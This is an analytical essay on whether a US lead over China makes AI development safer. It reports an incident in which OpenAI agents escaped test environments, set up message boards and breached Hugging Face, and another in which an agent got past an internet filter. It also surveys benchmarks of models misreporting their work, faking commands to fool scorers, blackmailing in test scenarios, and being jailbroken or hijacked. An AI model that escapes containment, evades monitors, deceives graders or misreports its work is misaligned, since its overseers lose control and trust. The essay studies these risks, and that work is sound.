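### Nobody has stronger AI than the leader

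The containment argument does not apply to the most capable system in the world, because if that system is misaligned, the defenders' AI is at best equally capable. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI's first account of the July incident blamed GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable" model that it had not yet released. Hugging Face could not have bought access to the unreleased model, even if the filters had let it use the best commercial models.

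A leader's system also tends to be better placed to do damage. It runs in one of the world's largest computing clusters, and its developer may give it access to internal software and research. Outsiders have had no chance to study it. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee their agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to solve the problem.

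A wider gap could make the leader's accidents worse. If the best American system were misaligned and Chinese developers had AI nearly as good, they might help contain it, or at least protect their own networks. If they were two years behind, they could do much less. Other American companies would probably provide most of the help, since several are close to the frontier. The gap between the best developer and the second best may therefore matter more for containment than the gap between the two countries. The invented example at the start of this reference kept the damage from the leader's release at 100 however wide the gap was. If a wider gap means fewer capable defenders, that figure should rise with the gap.

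People might also switch off the AI they need. In a scenario exercise in Washington, the players responded to a rogue AI by shutting down AI systems around the world. This took them a few months, and by then a very capable system was hiding on a few computers. The players had unplugged every system that might have competed with it, and they concluded that they had lost. The outcome of a game depends heavily on the organisers' assumptions, but the dilemma is realistic because a government might not know which systems it could still trust.

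### Do weak systems give useful warning?

A misaligned system that is too weak to do much harm can expose a problem while there is time to fix it. OpenAI describes the July incident as a "warning shot". The company delayed its largest planned training run and tightened the isolation of its test computers. Amodei cites the incident as one of his two reasons for wanting the whole industry to slow down.

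Smaller warnings had led to much less action. OpenAI missed several signs in the weeks before the breach and failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and noticed that agents had reached the internet. In early July, the agents overloaded the software server and it stopped working. The security team closed one known hole and rebuilt the server, which also wiped the message board, but the leaders of the response did not know about the board. OpenAI restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had set up another board.

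OpenAI could have caught them with software it already used elsewhere to monitor what agents write while they reason, but it did not run this software on the tests in question. The company estimates that the current version would have raised an alert more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI developed this version partly by studying the incident.

More capable systems may give less obvious warnings. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the records they examined contained faked commands, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The experiments were small, and the agents' written reasoning showed that the fakes were meant to fool the automatic scorer. But human investigators read the same records. A system that set out to deceive them could leave much less evidence, and a long period without incidents would then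 be little reason to think its developer had solved the problem.

A misaligned system that expects its developer to replace it within months has a reason to act while it can, even if it will probably fail. Some systems might therefore act early, which would produce more warnings from weak systems. But it would also mean that people could not count on a system to stay harmless until it was sure to succeed.

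Learning from an incident requires finding out why it happened. For that, investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview employees and search the training data, according to METR's proposals in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The outside investigators at OpenAI received more than a thousand unredacted records, but they looked mainly at a single week, and the company could remove non-public information from their report.

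An accident in the leading country also gives the follower a more useful warning than the leader would get from an accident in the follower's country. When an American system misbehaves, Chinese developers have some months to prepare before their own systems become as capable, provided the Americans publish what went wrong. American developers, however, have usually had equally capable systems for months by the time a Chinese system misbehaves. They may still learn something from the accident if it results from an unusual way of training or testing. But by the time a Chinese model can repeat the Hugging Face attack, the leading American developers will probably be running systems that could do considerably more damage.

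## Is the trailing developer more likely to release a misaligned model?

If a Chinese developer's system would do half as much damage as the best American one, but its chance of a misaligned release, m, is twice as high, the expected damage is the same for both.

### Why a follower might take more risks, or fewer

Safety work takes money and computing time, and Chinese developers are short of both. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Yet its market value rose about tenfold, to $65 billion, in the six months after it listed its shares in January 2026. Investors paying that price probably expect a steady supply of better models. A month of extra testing also uses up much of the time a company has to sell its best model, which will stay competitive for only a few months.

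On the other hand, a follower can learn from the leader's accidents and copy alignment methods the leader has already tried. Its models are also somewhat easier to test, because a less capable system is worse at deceiving its testers. And the Chinese government could use its great power over companies to hold back a model it considered dangerous.

### Tests of resistance to misuse

Most published safety tests of Chinese models measure how easily people can misuse them. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. One test used jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, while the American models complied with 8%.

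Another NIST test measured hijacking, in which an agent working on a legitimate task, such as dealing with someone's email, follows malicious instructions planted in text it comes across. Agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running leading American models. In the simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

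The US government had an interest in this result. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as a comparison of American and "adversary AI" and as proof that "American AI dominates". TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* adds that CAISI ran the downloaded weights itself, so the tests did not cover any filters on DeepSeek's own service.

Independent testers who did use DeepSeek's service reached a similar conclusion about a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. In *Security Stress Test*, a study for the research group FAR.AI, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found that the model refused every direct request for help with weapons, cyberattacks or terrorism, but that three kinds of jailbreak each succeeded in 98% to 100% of attempts. One of these jailbreaks had circulated on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model and worked unchanged.

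Results for other Chinese models released in 2026 are more mixed. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) cites an independent evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, published in April by Yong, Mahajan and colleagues, as evidence that K2.5 fails to refuse requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far more often than leading American models do. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did better in some respects. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on it, and none succeeded. It also seemed to resist attacks tailored to each model for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as the American models.

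GLM-5.2 also refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even under a jailbreak. But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved developing working software attacks with no stated malicious purpose, and it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such attacks either.

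None of these results measures m directly, because a model could fail both kinds of test without having harmful goals of its own. They are still indirect evidence of how carefully a developer works, since a company that leaves a well-known jailbreak unfixed may also overlook signs of misalignment. Hijacking could also make another developer's accident worse, because a misaligned system could plant instructions that take over other companies' agents.

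### Tests of deception

Comparisons of deception come closer to measuring misalignment. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models software tasks with impossible requirements, such as proving from a handful of tests that a program has no defects. A response counted as deceptive if the model recognised the problem in its written reasoning but presented the task as achievable in its answer. Each model did 60 tasks in both Chinese and English, then repeated them under pressure, with the user describing the consequences of failure.

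*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents report their own work honestly. The agents did everyday jobs in simulated apps, such as returning a purchase or clearing out an inbox, while the researchers put obstacles or conflicting instructions in their way. An automatic judge compared each agent's report with the record of what it had done. In one case, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of search quota and deleted no emails, but reported that it had deleted all the emails it was supposed to.

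| Developer | Claims an impossible task is achievable | The same, under pressure | Misreports its own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 2% | 0% (Claude Opus 5), 13% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| OpenAI | 3% (GPT-5.5) | 55% | 2% (GPT-6 Astra), 15% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Google | 91% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 97% | 16% (Gemini 3.8 Flash), 25% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| DeepSeek | 74% (V4 Pro) | 96% | 2% (V4.1 Flash) |
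| Z.ai | 63% (GLM-5.2) | 72% | 14% (GLM-5.3 FlashX) |
| Moonshot | 80% (Kimi K2.6) | 98% | Not tested |
| Alibaba | 36% (Qwen3.7-Max) | 61% | 6% (Qwen3.8 Flash) |

The first two columns of results come from Liu and colleagues, and the last from Zhang and colleagues. On impossible tasks without pressure, the Chinese models average 63% and the American ones 32%, but the worst model is Google's. On misreported work, the Chinese models average about 8% and the American ones about 12%. In both tests, American companies differ from each other far more than the two national averages do.

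The exact percentages may be somewhat unreliable. Each team used an AI judge from a model family that did badly in the test. Liu and colleagues checked their judge, Kimi K2.6, against human judgments of 100 responses, and it agreed with 94. Zhang and colleagues mostly tested the smaller, faster versions of the Chinese models, which may behave differently from the flagships.

Trailing does not by itself seem to make a developer's model deceptive. *DecepEval* (2026) reports that a GLM-5.3 model and GPT-5.6 Sol score similarly on long tasks but deceive at markedly different rates when given a reason to. Closely related models, such as Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, behave alike even though their capabilities differ. So a developer's training choices probably affect how deceptive its model is more than the number of months it trails.

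Some of the deception may be easy to prevent. Liu and colleagues suspect that it comes partly from a tendency to prioritize fulfilling the user's request. When they added a short instruction to be honest and allowed the models to refuse unreasonable requests, the average for the four Chinese models on impossible tasks fell from 63% to 18%. Qwen3.7-Max fell to 5%, close to the best American models. Any trailing developer could copy this measure, but an instruction that stops a model from promising too much may have no effect on a model that is hiding its goals.

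The evidence on more drastic behaviour is thinner. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), a self-published study by one person, used scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone, leak secrets or cause a death. DeepSeek V4 Pro used blackmail in 98% of runs, OpenAI's much older GPT-4o in 13% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Kimi K3 used it in 4% of runs on Moonshot's own service, and in 22% to 26% on another company's servers, without Moonshot's filter and with the model's reasoning switched off. K3 never leaked secrets or caused a death in these tests.

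These numbers are hard to compare because some of the models recognised the test. Claude's output called the scenario a test in 61% of runs, compared with 1% for DeepSeek. Claude's perfect record may therefore partly reflect how it behaves when it recognises a test. Kimi K3 often recognised the test too, and about half of the records that Agarwal checked by hand mentioned Anthropic, whose researchers had devised the scenarios.

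On this evidence, a Chinese developer is probably more likely than Anthropic to release a model that misleads its users, but not clearly more likely than Google. These tests mostly cover single tasks and short scenarios, so we don't know whether Chinese models are more likely to have lasting goals that conflict with their developers' intentions.

### Does a distilled model inherit its teacher's alignment?

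Chinese developers train partly on the outputs of American models, so they might copy some of those models' alignment along with their skills. *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) tested whether such traits carry over. Tang and Yen trained two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, one more willing to accept harm to people in pursuit of a business objective and one less willing. Both versions answered the same science questions and other reasoning problems. Tang and Yen then trained smaller models on only the correct answers, none of which involved harmful requests.

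The smaller models then ran imaginary operations in which they had to choose between their objective and people's safety. One model avoided harm in 59% of cases after learning from the cautious teacher and in 31% after learning from the reckless one. For another, the figures were 52% and 28%. Part of the effect came from about 2% of the positions in the text, where the two teachers would have chosen different next words. The words were often ordinary, so a developer could hardly find the trait by reading the training data.

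A teacher model can pass on misalignment to a student model that never trains on the teacher's text. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes this happening when the teacher only scored what the student wrote.

However, students do not reliably inherit their teacher's behavior. Tang and Yen found weaker effects with a teacher from Mistral, and one of the three students hardly changed. Nor did the students' willingness to refuse harmful requests consistently follow the teacher's. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) also reports mixed results for models distilled from a reasoning model. These models protected private information better than ordinary models did, but they gave stereotyped answers to 10.5% of harmless prompts, up from 4.9%, and made more errors in ethical judgments.

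Chinese models show little sign of having inherited honesty through distilled data. Anthropic has accused both DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling Claude, yet their models deceived users about impossible tasks in 74% and 80% of cases respectively, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.8. Later training may have undone any honesty they inherited, or Claude's outputs may have been too small a share of their training data to matter.

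Distillation could also spread a fault. If an American model had a tendency that its developer had missed, Chinese models trained on its outputs might acquire it too, which would raise the follower's m.

### Safety practice and rules in China

Chinese developers publish little about their own safety tests. Anthropic reports that by 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety results, and none had published tests concerning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter export controls on them, but CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 supports its finding. When Z.ai launched the model, it published scores for coding but none for hacking ability, resistance to hijacking or refusal of harmful requests. It may have run such tests without publishing the results.

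Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The rules don't apply to models that a company uses only internally.

In late 2025, *Nature* published an opinion piece arguing that China leads the world in AI governance and that other countries should join the international AI organisation China has proposed. Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, objected that China's rules had not made its models safe. He and his colleagues got DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max to explain how to produce fentanyl and anthrax, using a trick that OpenAI had blocked long before. R1 did so on DeepSeek's own website, where the company's risk controls were presumably active.

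Colville thinks the Chinese government values AI mainly as a way to raise the country's international standing. It wants AI to reach 70% of the economy and society within two years, and local governments have often ignored safety rules to meet such targets. China's internet regulator has published a framework that uses the language of international AI safety, but in commentary released with it, experts describe the framework as a way to win foreign trust so that Chinese AI can expand abroad.

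A safety rule with a commercial motive can still be useful, since a company that wants foreign customers has a reason to avoid scandals. Colville's tests are better evidence of weak enforcement against misuse than of misalignment, but they weaken the argument that state control makes Chinese developers careful. The state's influence may be strongest on political topics. NIST found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did.

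### What open weights change

Nobody can recall published weights, so a faulty open model can keep doing damage after its developer discovers the fault. Suppose a misaligned model does 10 units of damage a month, and its developer notices after three months. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can shut it down, and the damage stops at 30 units. If the weights are public, people may keep using their copies. Even if use then falls by 10% every month, those copies do another 90 units of damage (9 + 8.1 + 7.29 and so on), for a total of 120. Publication therefore raises D in the formula, even if m stays the same.

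Published weights also make it easier for a misaligned model to escape. A closed model has to steal its own weights before it can run elsewhere, while an open one can download them, and its developer can't monitor the copies. Users can also remove an open model's refusals, as CAISI points out, and retrain it in ways that introduce new faults.

The size of the best open models limits this danger for now. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and even the compact version that Moonshot published is about 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in memory. But many companies can rent enough chips to run it, and it can already do some harm. In tests by UK AISI and CAISI, K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in one of ten attempts, although the network had no active defenders.

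Moonshot released K3 in two steps, opening its hosted service on 16 July 2026 and publishing the weights on 27 July. The gap left some time for outside checks, and on 23 July UK AISI and CAISI reported that K3's safeguards were weak, but Moonshot published the weights on schedule. Eleven days is also very little time to look for misaligned goals, which are much harder to detect than a failure to refuse harmful requests.

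Anyone can inspect an open model without the developer's permission. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and tested it on its own servers. Agarwal compared Kimi K3 with and without Moonshot's filter and found that the model looked much less prone to blackmail in the hosted, filtered version. Outsiders usually can't make this comparison for a closed American model.

Open weights also let researchers look for deception inside a model. Zhang and colleagues fed records of other agents' work through the open model GLM-4.7-Flash and trained a simple detector on its internal activity. The detector caught 57% of the records containing false claims when set to raise a false alarm on 2% of honest turns, but only 19% when set to 1%. That is too unreliable to guarantee that a model is honest, but researchers could not build such a detector without access to a model's internal activity.

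Chinese companies may stop publishing their best models. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that they seemed to be moving away from open weights, while Colville had argued that government policy made such a change impossible. Z.ai and Moonshot have since published GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. If Chinese companies kept later models closed, they could withdraw a faulty one, but outsiders would be less likely to find the fault.

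## In theory, does a larger lead make the leader more careful?

Askell and colleagues expected a leading company to give up less safety the further ahead it is of the second company. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) reaches the same conclusion with a simple mathematical model, but only under strict assumptions.

### A race with one winner

In the model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. This 1 − s corresponds to the winner's m in the expected-cost formula, except that it covers the whole race instead of a year.

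Each team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses s, the follower can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. The follower's AI then works with a probability of about s − Δ, so overtaking is worth s − Δ to the follower. If it stays behind, the leader wins and succeeds with probability s, which is worth (1 − e)s to the follower. The follower is indifferent when

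s − Δ = (1 − e)s

and therefore when s = Δ/e. If the leader took any more precautions, the follower would do better by overtaking. The leader therefore chooses Δ/e, or total safety if Δ is at least as large as e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, although they explain the follower's decision only in words.

With e = 0.8 and a gap of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of s = 0.25. To overtake, the follower would have to cut its own safety to 0.05, which is worth 0.05 to it, the same as staying behind ((1 − e) × s = 0.2 × 0.25). With a gap of 0.6, the leader chooses s = 0.75, and both of the follower's options are worth 0.15. Tripling the gap cuts the chance of a disaster from 75% to 25%.

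Δ measures the lead relative to the time a team could save by dropping all its precautions, not in months, so these percentages are not forecasts. For a given lead in months, the leader chooses less safety when precautions slow developers down more. With e = 0.8 and a lead of seven months, Δ is about 0.58 and s is 0.73 if dropping all precautions would save a year. If it would save three years, Δ is only 0.19 and s falls to 0.24.

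The leader is this careful because, in the model, it has no other use for its lead. Winning by a day is worth as much as winning by a year, so the leader uses all the time it can spare on safety. A real company might prefer to use that time to win customers or move further ahead, so we can't infer from the model how American developers have used their lead.

### The nearest rival sets the pace

The formula depends only on the gap between the best and second-best teams. OpenAI's closest competitors are also American, so a wider gap between the United States and China might not make OpenAI any more careful.

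Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams dislike each other equally, but American companies might mind losing to each other less than Chinese companies would mind losing to them. The derivation extends easily to this case if each follower has its own Δ/e, and the leader's safety has to stay at or below the lowest of these values. Suppose an American rival is 0.1 behind with an enmity of 0.3, and a Chinese rival is 0.5 behind with an enmity of 0.9. The American rival limits the leader's safety to 0.33, while the Chinese rival would allow 0.56. The Chinese rival would affect the leader's safety only if it came within 0.3 of the leader, so nothing would change if it fell further behind.

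The formula also depends on how much the follower would mind losing. If the follower cares little about who wins, the leader can be very careful even with a small lead.

### More rivals, more enmity and more information

To calculate the average risk, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. If μ is large, skill usually decides the race, because dropping all precautions never adds more than 1 to a team's score. If μ is small, recklessness can make up for a lack of skill. With an enmity of 0.8, their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

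| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 0.6 | Five teams, μ = 0.6 | Two teams, μ = 2 | Five teams, μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 63% | 85% | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 78% | 88% | 27% | 60% |
| Every team's capability | 75% | 88% | 35% | 60% |

More enmity never lowers the risk. With two fully informed teams and μ = 0.6, cutting enmity from 0.8 to 0.4 reduces the chance of disaster from 75% to 52%.

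Extra teams usually raise the risk because they narrow the gap between the best two teams. With μ = 0.6, that gap averages 0.2 with two teams and 0.1 with five. But extra teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With μ = 10, the chance of disaster is about 1.1% with two teams and 0.2% with five, because only teams with low capability cut corners and the best of five teams is less likely to be one of them.

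Later models give different results for how the number of rivals affects risk. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), companies divide their resources between speed and safety, and splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies shifts it towards speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. In a model by Polborn (2025), the danger comes from having at least two competitors, but adding more makes everyone less reckless. There, the most reckless competitor alone determines how much risk the others can end up taking. If this model described the present race, one careless Chinese company could matter more than the average conduct of all the others.

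The race is safest when nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, because no team can tell that the contest is close. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if that capability is low, so a disaster is likely only if all the teams are weak. When everyone's capability is public, even a very capable leader cuts corners if it sees a rival close behind. With two teams, public knowledge is more dangerous than each team knowing only its own capability when μ is 2, but slightly safer when μ is 0.6.

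American and Chinese developers know a good deal about each other's released models but much less about those still used only internally, so their situation lies between the last two rows of the table.

### Adding luck

In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. They give the leader a chance of winning of

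1 / (1 + exp(−λ × difference in scores))

where λ, which they write as m, is the decisiveness of the race. With a score 0.2 higher than its rival's, a team wins 55% of the time if λ is 1 and 88% of the time if λ is 10. As λ grows without limit, the higher score always wins and the leader's safety is again Δ/e.

The race is generally safer when luck plays a larger part in who wins. When decisiveness (λ) is low, cutting corners barely improves a team's chance of winning, so teams have little reason to accept the danger, whereas a tiny advantage can decide the race when λ is high. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect λ to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high near the end. If so, a lead of a few months might do little for safety now, because teams have less reason to cut corners anyway, and much more in the final stage.

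Luck also changes the effect of information. In an example with two states, an enmity of 0.9 and μ = 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when λ is below about 6. A follower that learns it is far behind may stop cutting corners. Above that value, public knowledge is more dangerous, mainly because close rivals discover how close they are.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of intercontinental missiles, perhaps hoping that the United States would give up. American officials believed they were far behind and hurried to build their own. In 1961 they learned that the Soviet Union had four missiles, compared with 40 American ones. The case shows that a false belief about the gap can speed up a race, but it concerns how many weapons each side built much more than how carefully it built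 them.

The assumption that a disaster is equally bad for everyone also matters. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that autocracies may mind disasters less than democracies do. In their model, a democracy racing such an autocracy takes fewer precautions than it would against another democracy. If they are right about autocracies, an American lead over China would bring less safety than the same lead over a democratic rival.

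### The loser's AI can still do harm

The 2013 model assumes that only the winner uses its AI. But a Chinese developer that comes second would probably still release its system, perhaps with fewer precautions.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also calculate how careful the follower would be if the higher score always won. The follower chooses (1 − e) times the leader's level of safety, which keeps its score just behind the leader's, so it would win if the leader took more precautions. With e = 0.8, the follower's safety is 0.05 when the gap is 0.2 and 0.15 when the gap is 0.6. A wider gap makes the follower more careful too, but still far less careful than the leader.

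If the follower also runs its AI, its recklessness adds to the risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues model this by treating the overall chance of avoiding disaster as a weighted average of both sides' safety. Suppose the leader's safety counts for 70%, the follower's for 30%, and neither side changes its choices. The chance of disaster is then 81% with the narrow gap and 43% with the wide one, compared with 75% and 25% when only the leader's AI matters. Widening the gap therefore reduces the risk by 38 percentage points instead of 50.

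In the full model, the two sides would also change their choices, and both would become less careful, at least when enmity is high. Precautions slow only the side that takes them, and they now do less to prevent a disaster because the other side can also cause one.

### When safety research makes the race riskier

In the analysis so far, the teams choose once and the race ends. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022, preliminary draft) models a race in which two states choose again in every period. Each can wait and learn more about the technology, use a weaker version that it understands fairly well, or use the most powerful version it can build. The most powerful version is the most likely both to win the race and to cause a disaster. A state that waits long enough masters the technology and can use it safely, but its rival may win in the meantime.

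Making the most powerful version safer can increase the total risk in this model. In one example, with enmity at 0.3 and one state ahead, both states wait if the most powerful version has more than about a 20% chance of causing a disaster at each use. If the follower catches up before either has mastered the technology, they use only the weaker version. Between about 17% and 20%, the follower still waits, but both states will use their most powerful version if the follower catches up. Below about 17%, both use it straight away. Research that reduces the danger from just above 20% to just below 17% makes a disaster more likely, because states that would have waited no longer do.

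Large enough safety improvements reduce the total risk, since a nearly safe technology does little harm even if everyone rushes to use it. Safety research also helps more reliably when enmity is high. Very hostile rivals may already be using the most powerful versions of their technology, so making those versions safer cannot tempt them to start.

For this reason, copying American alignment methods may not make Chinese developers safer. A method that makes a model much safer would probably help, but one that only makes it look safe enough to release might lead a developer to deploy the model when it would otherwise have kept testing.

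### When a gap is more dangerous than a tie

In the 2013 model, a wider gap never makes the leader less careful. Stafford and colleagues find that it can, because the follower may gamble. If losing would hurt the follower badly and its weaker technology still has a reasonable chance of winning, the follower may use that technology before it understands the dangers. If it caught up with the leader, it could achieve as much with a version it understood better, so the risk would fall.

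The leader may take more risks if it expects the follower to cause a disaster soon, because it then has a reason to use its own AI early and end the race. The 2013 model leaves out this motive. In that model the follower's AI never runs, so the leader has no such disaster to prevent.

The follower waits if losing would hurt it less or if its technology is too weak to give it much chance of winning, and a gap is then safer than a tie. The risk is often lowest when the follower is so far behind that it has almost no hope of winning. A widening gap could therefore make the race more dangerous at first, as an equal rival falls behind and becomes desperate, and safer later, once that rival gives up.

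It is hard to say where Chinese developers stand on this scale. They are close enough to build very capable systems, but it is unclear whether a system seven months behind the best could win a decisive advantage. IFP's best case, a US lead of more than two years, would bring them closer to giving up. Extending the lead from seven months to nine might only make them more desperate. Stafford and colleagues warn against treating their results as a general case for widening or narrowing gaps, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better.

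Their model also leaves out agreements. In other models, such as *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), countries can choose not to race. Hidden progress makes this restraint harder to sustain. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a longer delay between building a system and deploying it lets a company gain a larger lead before its rival can respond.

### People and language models in a race game

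All these models assume that teams calculate their best option correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies, and 340 completed the game. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

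The player who had moved furthest won 100 units of the game's currency, but might then lose all their earnings in a setback. The chance of a setback was proportional to the fraction of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a winner who had played Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to look for two effects and found neither. People played Unsafe about equally often in the 60% and 90% groups, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the strongest was imitation. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe roughly doubled if the opponent had just done so.

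The evidence about leads is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. But this effect was barely statistically significant, and only when the analysis accounted for the player's first-round choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again.

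The rules of the game may also have produced part of the effect. Only winners could suffer a setback, and losers kept their money from each round however they had played. Playing Unsafe was therefore riskier for a player who was ahead than for one who was behind. A misaligned release, by contrast, would threaten everyone, including the developer that was losing the race.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to language models. In the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 33% for Claude Opus 5, 17% for GPT-5-nano, and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models.

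In races with three to five players, the effect of being ahead depended on the model's instructions. With no instructions about its character, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 20% of its decisions when it was leading or tied for the lead, and in 33% when it was last. When the researchers told it to act as an executive with a strong appetite for risk, it chose Unsafe 63% of the time in the lead and 50% in last place. GPT-5.4-nano, without such instructions, behaved almost the same in either position.

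It is unclear how well the models understood the game. When Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a round had changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. A model with that weakness could make sensible-looking choices without tracking whether it was ahead.

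## In practice, have American developers used their lead for safety?

Some people in American AI have a strategy for the United States to get further ahead of China and then use part of that lead to make AI safe. American companies have delayed several models for safety reasons, but there is little sign that their lead over China made the delays possible.

### The strategy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out the strategy in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays. He wrote that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" parts of it for safety. He expected the most dangerous period to begin when AI could automate AI research and progress suddenly sped up. Developers might then need to delay for six months to make sure their systems were safe, or move much of their computing power to alignment research. He thought a two-year lead over China would give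 them time to do this, but with a two-month lead they would almost certainly rush ahead.

Aschenbrenner thought an early safety treaty was fanciful, because a lead of a few months might be decisive and either side could gain one by cheating. He wanted the United States to offer China a deal only once American victory was clear. Under that deal, China would accept safety rules in return for a share of the benefits and a promise of non-interference.

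Amodei wants to begin slowing down now. In his September 2026 essay, he writes that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Researchers can learn much more from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators access like an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on common limits, and democracies would then seek agreements with authoritarian governments.

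The lead over China limits the second step. Qian quotes Amodei's warning that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. Amodei therefore wants to widen the lead first, or at least at the same time. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) lists his proposals, including tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, an end to smuggling and remote access, and better protection against theft of model weights. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* likewise argues that the main task for democracies is to avoid squandering the advantage they already have.

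If the follower keeps its speed, each month of delay shortens the leader's lead by a month. Stopping completely for six months and working at half speed for a year both delay the leader by six months. With a seven-month lead, the six-month delay that Aschenbrenner imagined would leave one month, and the year or two that Amodei wants would be longer than the whole lead.

Amodei thinks his measures could widen the American lead over the next three to five years, but he fears that a misaligned swarm of agents could take over the internet within six to 12 months. If he is right about both, developers will need the extra time before they have the larger lead. The problem would be smaller if Chinese developers slowed down too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that they might, because they would have fewer new American models to learn from.

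### Delays after accidents

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, both times after its agents misbehaved. After the Hugging Face incident in July, it stopped part of the reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

The second pause came in September, when an agent in a training run got past an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools.

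A company has good reasons to stop after such accidents even without a lead. It may face lawsuits and investigations, and it can't safely continue a training run whose agents keep escaping. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents. These pauses are therefore weak evidence that a lead makes developers careful. A larger lead might still have made them longer, since a company with a close Chinese rival would have been under more pressure to restart.

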